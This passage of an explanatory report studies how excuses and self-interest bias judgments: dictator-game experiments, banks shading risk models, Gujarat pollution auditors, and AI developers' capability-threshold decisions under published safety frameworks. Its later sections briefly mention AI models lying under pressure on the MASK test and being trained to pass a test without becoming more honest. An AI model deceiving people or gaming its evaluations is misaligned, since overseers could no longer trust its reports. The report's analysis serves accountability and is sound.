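| Regner, after trust | Computer may overrule | 6 percent | 38 percent |
| Grubiak, after promises | Cut-off during a task | 24 percent | 51 percent |
| Grubiak, no chance to promise | Cut-off during a task | 79 percent | 81 percent |

In experiments where having an excuse has an effect, it increases selfish choices by 27 to 38 percentage points. Most of these experiments compare different groups, so they measure how much the average changes but don't identify which people changed. They therefore don't establish that about a third of people are honest only when they have no excuse.

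*Wigglers and the Willing* studied 376 people in Colombia and 274 in the United States, each of whom made three kinds of decision. In one, they divided money between themselves and another person. In another, they divided it between two other people, so they had nothing to gain. In the third, their own money was again at stake, but they had plausible deniability. For each kind of decision, the study recorded the point at which they switched between options, with a higher point meaning more self-interest.

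A sizable minority took advantage of deniability, but the amounts were small, especially in the United States. About a third of the subjects switched at the same point in all three decisions, as if they followed a rule regardless of who gained or who could tell. Only 8 percent fit the average pattern of being most selfish with deniability, less selfish without it, and least selfish with nothing at stake. The study also ran conceptual replications with 288 people in Colombia and 353 in the United States.

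These results fit the division between a commitment type and a normal type, but it is less clear that using excuses is a fixed trait. Ahumada and colleagues compared how the same people behaved in different experiments. In Exley's original data, people who were openly selfish in one setting tended to be openly selfish in another (correlation 0.48), but those who avoided information were no more likely than others to use risk as an excuse (correlation −0.02). The replication also found no link between avoiding information and using risk as an excuse.

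An audience that catches someone using one excuse may therefore learn little about whether that person would use another. Another explanation, from Ahumada and colleagues, is that people may feel they can use only a limited number of excuses in front of the same observer within a short time. If so, someone who had just used one might behave better for a while.

### Repeated play when signals are noisy

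Recipients in these experiments couldn't respond to a suspicious result. In a repeated game, the other player can retaliate, and must decide how much bad luck to allow for.

Retaliating at once reduces cooperation when moves can go wrong by accident. Suppose two players start by cooperating and then copy each other's last visible move, but one move in eight is accidentally flipped. A single accident starts a series of retaliations. By the eighth round, each player's visible move is cooperative only about 55 percent of the time, and in the long run only 50 percent, even though neither player ever defects except by accident or in retaliation.

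A more lenient player might wait for two defections in a row before retaliating. Someone who always means to cooperate will defect by mistake in two consecutive rounds with probability 1 in 64, so this rule would seldom punish innocent players. But it would also protect dishonest ones, because a partner who deliberately defects every other round will show two defections in a row in only about one in nine pairs of consecutive rounds.

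Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) studied this choice in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. In their main treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and players saw only their partner's resulting move. Players cooperated much more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium. Under those payoffs, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies didn't retaliate after a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing a defection.

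In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009), Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette gave both players only a shared noisy signal of their conduct. As the signal became less accurate, players cooperated less. In a later experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, players still cooperated despite the noise, but they used more lenient strategies than when they could see each other's choices.

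Together, these experiments suggest that people allow for honest error, as a patient audience should. A player who defects only occasionally can benefit from this. But the experimenters told players exactly how often errors occurred, so nobody could mislead them about the error rate.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

Audiences also care about what a failure reveals. Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked people to judge an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that the applicant had broken them on purpose. The applicant either apologised or denied responsibility.

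An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. The usual explanation is that people treat one mistake as weak evidence about ability, because competent people sometimes make mistakes. But most people think an honest person would hardly ever cheat, so they treat one admitted act of cheating as strong evidence about character.

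Likelihood ratios show how large the difference can be. Suppose competent people make a certain mistake 20 percent of the time and incompetent people make it 60 percent of the time. After one mistake, an observer who started with even odds should put the probability of incompetence at 75 percent. If honest people cheat 1 percent of the time and dishonest people 30 percent, one act of cheating should raise the probability of dishonesty from 50 to 97 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but they explain why someone who deliberately broke a rule would rather apologise for it as a mistake.

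Falsely apologising for a mistake is risky if the truth may come out. Kim and colleagues found that when later evidence showed guilt, people who had denied responsibility regained less trust than those who had apologised. Such an apology isn't quite the same as a denial, since it accepts blame but misstates the motive. Repeated apologies also become less convincing, because a reliable actor should make fewer mistakes over time or admit that the task is beyond its ability.

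### How far the results reach

The experiments are good evidence that some people behave worse when they can blame chance, ignorance or confusion. The evidence is strongest for hidden information, where a large replication found almost the same effect as the original study. It is more mixed for relationships that involve trust. There is little reason to expect the same percentages in other settings.

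Many of the subjects were students making anonymous decisions over small sums. Dictators gained $1 by being selfish, and Grubiak's students gained £4. Larger gains would increase the temptation, but someone who expects to deal with the same people for years also has more to lose. In the one-shot games, a selfish choice could damage a person's image, but they had no future business to lose. These experiments therefore isolate the wish to look good, while the reputation models deal with the income that comes from being trusted.

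Decisions in organisations also involve more people. Sharing a decision can make each person feel less responsible, as it did for the paired dictators, but it also means that colleagues may know the official explanation is false and records may show it. The dictators who could blame the timer decided alone, so no colleague could contradict them.

The experimenters also didn't ask anyone to interpret a vaguely worded rule. Subjects knew which choice was fair, or could find out with a click. Their excuses were about who had made the choice, what it would do, or whether they had understood it. The results on convenient beliefs and errors suggest that people would often favour whichever reading of a vague rule benefits them, but these experiments don't measure how often.

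## Evidence from firms that measure their own compliance

Some companies measure their own compliance with a rule. Studies of banks and factories suggest that these measurements tend to favor the company when an unfavorable result would be expensive.

### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. Regulators require a minimum amount because governments protect depositors and sometimes rescue failing banks, which tempts banks to borrow too much and take too many risks. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how the rule for setting this minimum changed. Under an international agreement called Basel I, regulators sorted assets into broad categories, each with a flat capital requirement. A bank therefore needed as much capital for a loan to a sound company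 as for one to a shaky company in the same category.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan and required them to hold more capital against riskier loans. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks ran more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters. A low estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, and because honest modellers can disagree about a loan's risk, the bank can defend that estimate as its best judgment. To find out whether banks lower their estimates to reduce required capital, researchers look for cases in which the reward for a low estimate changes but the risk does not.

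### Trading losses above the forecast

Banks also use their own models to set the capital they need for trading in shares, bonds and currencies. Each bank reports its value at risk, an amount that its losses should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, compared these forecasts with the banks' actual losses. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank's model is accurate, its losses should exceed the forecast 0.63 times per quarter on average. A riskier bank should report a higher value at risk, but its losses shouldn't exceed that figure more often, so they could test the forecasts without knowing how risky each bank was.

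Begley and colleagues' main sample covers 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. On average, losses exceeded the forecast 0.54 times per quarter, close to the expected number. But a bank that began a quarter with one standard deviation less capital exceeded its forecast 1.17 more times in that quarter. The comparison controls for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all of them. They roughly estimate that the effect is equivalent to understating risk by about 20 percent. The average capital requirement for trading in 2008 was about $1.7 billion, so understating risk by that much could reduce the capital a bank had to hold by more than $300 million.

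Regulators try to discourage this by counting how many times each bank's losses exceeded its forecast in the past year. A bank with four or fewer such losses faces no extra scrutiny. A bank with five to nine must show that its model is sound and usually needs more capital, and one with ten or more may lose permission to use the model.

If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank with an accurate model has about one chance in nine of exceeding its forecast at least five times in a year. A bank that understates its risk by 20 percent for one quarter, and reports accurately for the other three, has about one chance in three, so it avoids scrutiny about two times in three. If it does draw scrutiny, it can plausibly blame bad luck, because that many exceedances are only about three times as likely as they would be with an accurate model.

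Bad models could produce the same pattern if the banks least prepared for the financial crisis also lost the most capital in it. Begley and colleagues addressed this by using the line between four and five breaches a year. A bank that has exceeded its forecast three times in three quarters can expect to finish the year with about four breaches, so it has good reason to be careful. A bank that already has four will probably cross the line anyway, and further breaches add less to its costs. Model quality is unlikely to differ sharply between banks with three breaches and banks with four.

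Banks with four to seven recent breaches exceeded their forecasts an average of 2.48 times in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 times for banks with two or three. Low capital also had a stronger effect in the group with more breaches. Begley and colleagues found no meaningful results when they divided the banks at a different number of breaches.

The sample above the line is small, with only 24 of 445 quarterly observations between four and eight. Most of the evidence also comes from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and controlled for differences between banks and quarters, they could no longer distinguish the effect of capital from zero. Banks may understate their risk mainly when they badly need capital, or the crisis may have exposed weaknesses that the tests didn't fully account for. Sizova later found evidence of under-reporting in a larger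 data set.

### Two opinions of the same borrower

Researchers can compare what different banks report about loans to the same company. Behn and colleagues could do this in Germany because supervisors approved the new models one group of loans at a time.

Suppose two banks lend to the same manufacturer. Each estimates the probability that the manufacturer will default within a year, a probability that doesn't depend on either loan's terms. The supervisor has approved the first bank's model for this group of loans, so a lower estimate reduces the capital that bank must hold. The second bank is still waiting for approval, so its estimate doesn't affect how much capital it must hold.

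Banks reported default probabilities 22 to 29 percent lower for the same company in the same year when the estimate affected their required capital than when it didn't. If a bank whose required capital didn't depend on the estimate reported 0.38 percent, the median in the study, a bank whose required capital did would typically report between 0.27 and 0.30 percent. The lower estimates reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The same banks had both kinds of loan, and the result held after allowing for differences between banks in each year, so the gap can't be explained by some banks being more optimistic in general.

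Nobody could prove such a bias from one loan, and it would be hard to detect even in a year of data on 10,000 independent loans. At an estimated default probability of 0.30 percent, 30 defaults would be expected that year, compared with about 38 if the true probability were 0.38 percent. But even if the lower estimate were right, chance would produce 38 or more defaults in about one year in eleven. Real defaults often come in waves, which makes the bias even harder to detect.

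The interest rates are more revealing, because a bank that really thought a company was safer should have been willing to lend to it at a lower rate. But banks charged similar or higher rates on the loans they reported as less risky, and their losses on these loans were also similar or higher.

The bias was larger where a low estimate saved more capital or the rules left more to the bank's judgment. Banks short of capital reported lower default probabilities than other banks did, even for the same company in the same period. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent, if they had used actual default rates instead of the probabilities they reported.

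Even so, employees may not have deliberately lowered the numbers. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its reported default probability didn't change significantly. The gap was larger for loans made in the year after the reform, whose estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about one point more in 2010, than those for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A loan officer may apply an approved model in good faith even though the bank's incentives shaped the model or the choice of borrowers. For the regulator, the bank is then much like the surveyor whose bonus affects a sincere opinion.

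In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks. The effect was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. Understating risk saves more capital when a loan is large or risky, and is harder to detect when the loan is opaque. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that those estimates contained less information. In a 2014 version of the study, Plosser and Santos found that reported default probabilities could differ by as much as one percentage point across a loan portfolio.

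Banks also disagree for innocent reasons. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared the risk estimates that nine large American banks gave the same syndicated loans. The banks' default probabilities differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. However, many banks did differ consistently in how much they expected to lose after a default, which affected their required capital.

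A comparison with the median can't detect a bias that all the banks share, and may miss one that appears only when a bank is short of capital. But it shows that a low estimate alone is poor evidence of shading. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links disagreement among lenders to their models and private information as well as their incentives. The case that banks shade their estimates depends on those estimates falling when a low one becomes more valuable.

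### Auditors who work for the plants they inspect

Until a reform in 2009, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat all chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the state's pollution control board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what difference this made. Auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons and send their readings to the board. The board could withdraw an auditor's licence for false reports, but it thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

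Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants chose their own auditors and preferred lenient ones, so an auditor could win business by becoming known for unreliable, lenient reports.

Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to a sample of plants and measured the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 percent of ordinary plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

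| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | Auditors | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| Plants in the reform | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Readings can cluster just under a limit without anyone falsifying them. A plant may clean its smoke only as much as the law requires, or regulators may have set a limit that most plants can just meet. In either case, independent readings would cluster there too. The independent readings in Gujarat were spread widely, so Duflo and colleagues could rule out both explanations. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. They probably favoured figures just below it because these would attract less attention than very clean results.

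One suspicious reading still proves little. Pollution changes from day to day, and the typical re-check in the reform came ten days after the audit. Nearly one in five honest particle readings also fell just below the limit. Many such readings together are much stronger evidence. If an auditor honestly takes ten independent particle readings at typical plants, the chance that at least seven fall just below the limit is less than one in a thousand.

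### What the reform changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution control board on an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants in a new system for two years. These plants were randomly assigned auditors instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. The colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings.

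In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The scheme compared each auditor's average readings with those of the colleges, so it could reward accuracy without proving that any particular report was false.

The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80 percent, from 29 to roughly 5 percent. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the whole change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants in the reform than at other plants. As the table shows, auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

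Duflo and colleagues also found that, about six months after the last audits, plants under the reform polluted less than plants outside it, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants outside the reform account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are given less weight. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

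The board's penalties help explain why. For plants that polluted less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off electricity, compared with more than 70% for plants that polluted more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but changed much less for plants slightly over the limit.

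The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution at plants in the reform rose sharply when it began. But the bonus began for every auditor in the reform at the same time, so there was no random comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. They also warn that the benefits might fade if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

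### How these firms differ from AI developers

Banks and factories answer to regulators who can penalize them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. Both settings therefore show how firms respond to official requirements and penalties, whereas a reputation depends on whether customers or the public lose trust. Regulators may also be lenient. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, a study by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues of a 2011 European capital exercise, found that banks inflated their reported capital without a matching increase in shareholders' funds, and that national authorities seem to have tolerated it. A developer that faces no penalty may be freer to bias its judgments in its own favor, but it may also gain less from doing so.

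The size of the bias in Gujarat is a poor guide to other industries, because regulators, auditors and plants there all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. Duflo and colleagues also had more than 13,000 audit readings to analyse. A developer that makes only a handful of threshold decisions a year produces too few for such methods, and written judgments can't show bias by clustering just below a numerical limit.

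Outsiders can also learn fairly soon whether a bank or an auditor was wrong. Trading losses appear the next day, defaults within a year or so, and a second team can measure the same chimney within two weeks. Outside evaluators can repeat some tests of an AI model, but a threshold often concerns what someone might do with the model. If nobody misuses a model that its developer placed below a threshold, the developer may have judged it correctly, or nobody may have tried.

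## Where judgment enters a capability threshold

An AI developer makes many smaller decisions before deciding whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) describes the procedure for the company's Claude models in enough detail to follow a threshold decision from start to finish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) leave similar choices to the developer.

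### Which models and which dangers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse a newly released model only if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model that only its own staff use, it asks whether the risks "significantly exceed" those of earlier models, and it has 30 days to publish once it decides that they do. A developer could delay an analysis by treating each new model as a modest update, but not forever, because each new model is compared with those already analysed, and small improvements add up.

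The developer also chooses which dangers get a threshold. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. OpenAI puts less well understood dangers into research categories and is still developing threat models and tests for them.

### How much help is significant

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for the same danger refers to "meaningful" assistance. Google DeepMind's framework addresses "severe risks" from "high-impact capabilities".

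Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task without a model, and 16 of another 100 complete it with one. Three readers could honestly describe this result in different ways. One could say that the model raised the success rate by 60 percent, which sounds large. Another could say that it raised the rate by 6 percentage points, which may not. A third could say that the trial found nothing, because even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in ten.

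Some wording is tighter. Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, concerns a model that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "small" could mean hundreds, the team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The suggested comparison is with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline matters because, if testers compared each new model with last year's, each might add only a little, even though together they had made the attack much easier.

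Cybersecurity thresholds involve similar choices. In September 2026, OpenAI described Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Somebody had to decide how many systems were enough and what counted as well protected.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more mathematical. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, and because yearly gains multiply, that is an 81-fold improvement.

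Even this definition leaves room for argument. Suppose progress from other sources slows to threefold a year, while AI tools contribute another threefold, for a total of ninefold. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, since ninefold growth would take two years without them, but the total is no faster than before. Version 3.4 makes clear that Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the pace must also be double the fastest pace sustained without significant help from AI.

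Anthropic may also rely on what it "observe[s] or expect[s]". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 filing the company said it had met this threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Forecasts let a developer act before the evidence is complete, but outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a test result.

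### Which tests, and how hard to try

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several fixed rules from its first policy with more flexible ones.

| Question | 2023 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence counts? | Tests specified in advance | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| How hard must testers try? | For example, use 1 percent of compute to draw out abilities | Match the effort expected from real attackers |
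| How much margin is needed? | A sixfold buffer for further scaling | Informal estimates of how abilities will grow |
| What must safeguards include? | Specific controls | Whatever achieves the required level of protection |

Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. One of its own thresholds supports this argument. The 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later Anthropic concluded that those abilities, at the level it had chosen, didn't justify such safeguards, and used them to trigger further testing instead. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer dropped a threshold because it was too low or because it had become inconvenient.

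The amount of effort testers put in can reverse a result. If a model solves a task in 20 percent of attempts, a tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail. An attacker might well let it try ten times, and a tester who does the same and can recognise a correct answer has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, still lists lapses from a 2024 review of its own compliance. Some of its tests hadn't used basic methods such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Others weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin the policy then required. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated what its models could do, and that the lapses posed minimal risk. It disclosed them voluntarily, which counts in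 its favour, but it was both finding its own lapses and judging how much they mattered.

Several small choices can together make a model appear to fall below a threshold it actually exceeds. Suppose a model has 1.5 times the threshold ability, and five choices about wording, tests and effort each lower the developer's estimate by 10 percent. The estimate is then 1.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.89 times the threshold. Honest errors of the same size would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, so they would partly cancel out. An auditor who examined each choice separately might find all five defensible.

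### Reading the results and signing off

When test results conflict, the outcome may depend on the burden of proof. If the evidence suggests a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer that must rule out a crossing will treat the threshold as crossed, while one that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not will do nothing. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automated AI research in its policy at the time, but added that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

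At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and the officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, so the same two people can apply a threshold, interpret it and propose a new one.

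Other people inside the company can object. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. If a staff member reports the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These rules make it harder for two executives to hide a decision that colleagues think is wrong, but they do less to counter a bias that most of the company shares.

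Outside checks are weaker. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. A fuller external review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model covered by the published report crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the report omits information that a reader would need to assess its conclusions. So a developer that wrongly decided a model fell short of the threshold would also avoid the review most likely to reveal the mistake. The trust can close this gap by requesting a review at any time.

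Anthropic may also invite reviewers when it doesn't have to. In 2026, for example, METR examined the pace of Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the co-founder Sam McCandlish as accepting that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

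Google DeepMind commits on its website to involving outsiders "where required or appropriate". A review of the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

### Whether the safeguards are enough

Once a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it must judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

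A developer's commitments can depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since developers keep much of their progress secret, each can only estimate how close its rivals are.

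Anthropic also separates its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Declaring that a threshold has been crossed therefore burdens Anthropic less than it would if the stricter measures were binding. This gives the company less reason to avoid a declaration, but a declaration also brings less protection.

### Applying safeguards without declaring a crossing

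If a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may apply that threshold's safeguards without declaring that the model has crossed it. This is called precautionary activation.

OpenAI did this with Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not classified Astra as critical but had already paused any work on it that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. The formal declaration on Astra came 25 days after the August announcement, following further tests.

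Precaution can make sense long before anyone is confident that a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards and *H* the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth their cost when *pH* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*H*. If the harm is 50 times the cost, anything above a 2 percent chance justifies the safeguards, though few people would declare a threshold crossed on a chance that small.

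A precautionary statement also commits the developer to less. If later tests show that the model was harmless, the developer was still right that it couldn't rule out the danger at the time, and it can lift the safeguards without retracting anything. Some duties may not apply. For example, doubt alone doesn't trigger Anthropic's mandatory external review.

If a developer applies every safeguard that crossing the threshold would require, it gains little by avoiding a declaration that the threshold has been crossed, because it already bears most of the burden. The audience has more reason to be suspicious if the developer applies only some of the safeguards, or applies them only after release.

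Developers can also take precautions by writing reports. In late 2025, it was becoming hard for Anthropic to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for AI research, so it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the model did not reach the threshold.

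### When the rule itself may change

Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect, but it needn't give advance notice.

By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions in under three years, five of them since February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for novel weapons.

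Anthropic changed the research threshold twice in four months, and both times it chose the reading that would take longer to meet. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant doubling the speed of progress itself, which is harder because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In July it excluded cases in which AI offsets a slowdown from other causes.

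That pattern deserves attention, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold. The company said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define, and both changes fit that aim. Four months after the second change, it also declared that the threshold had been met.

OpenAI was revising its thresholds while Astra was approaching one of them. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework because its models were nearing or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Developers learn most about a threshold when a model comes close to it, but that is also when loosening it would benefit them most. A developer could reduce suspicion by applying the old wording to models it had already trained.

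### Thresholds stated as numbers

A bright-line threshold removes many of these choices by fixing a number on a named public test. Elon Musk's xAI set such a limit for honesty in its August 2025 risk management framework. It would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to state the opposite.

Anyone with access to the model can repeat such a test. If outsiders measured a lie rate of 60 percent, xAI could hardly attribute it to chance, because on a test of 1,000 independent questions, a model that really lies 45 percent of the time has only about one chance in a thousand of exceeding even 50 percent.

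But someone still has to judge whether half is an acceptable rate and whether lying on the test predicts dangerous behaviour elsewhere. The developer also decides which version of the model to test and what instructions to give it. It may train the model to do well on the test without making it more honest in general, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed numerical limits that all AI developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On OpenAI's main data set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a later model began to solve open mathematical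 problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70.

Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different data, that perplexity doesn't translate directly into the ability to do particular tasks, and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. The published figures come from OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them, and they don't yet give a bright-line threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that interpreting any shared standard will require "some degree of judgment".

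### What outsiders and the law can check

Researchers have tried to measure how much the published frameworks commit companies to by scoring twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best current practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

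The researchers concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also depend on the chosen criteria and weights, and they measure what companies have written down. A company with a vague framework may behave well, but outsiders would have trouble confirming it.

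California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

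Developers set their own thresholds, and the wording affects what a prosecutor must prove. If a framework requires safeguards at a fixed test score, the score determines whether they were required. If it requires them when the developer determines that a model is dangerous, a developer that made no such determination may not have broken the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor would probably need internal records to show that a convenient judgment was dishonest.

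Developers can also write a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework for Senate Bill 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and Europe. The Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond those requirements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic could breach the Responsible Scaling Policy and damage its reputation without breaking the law.

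## Disputed threshold decisions in 2025 and 2026

Between August 2025 and September 2026, critics accused xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their safety frameworks, interpreting them in their own favor or weakening them. Many of the accusations came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. It is not neutral, so its interpretations of the frameworks need as much scrutiny as the companies' own.

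### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule that a model must lie less than half the time on MASK left the least room for interpretation. As xAI (2025) published it on August 20, the rule contained no exception for particular kinds of model.

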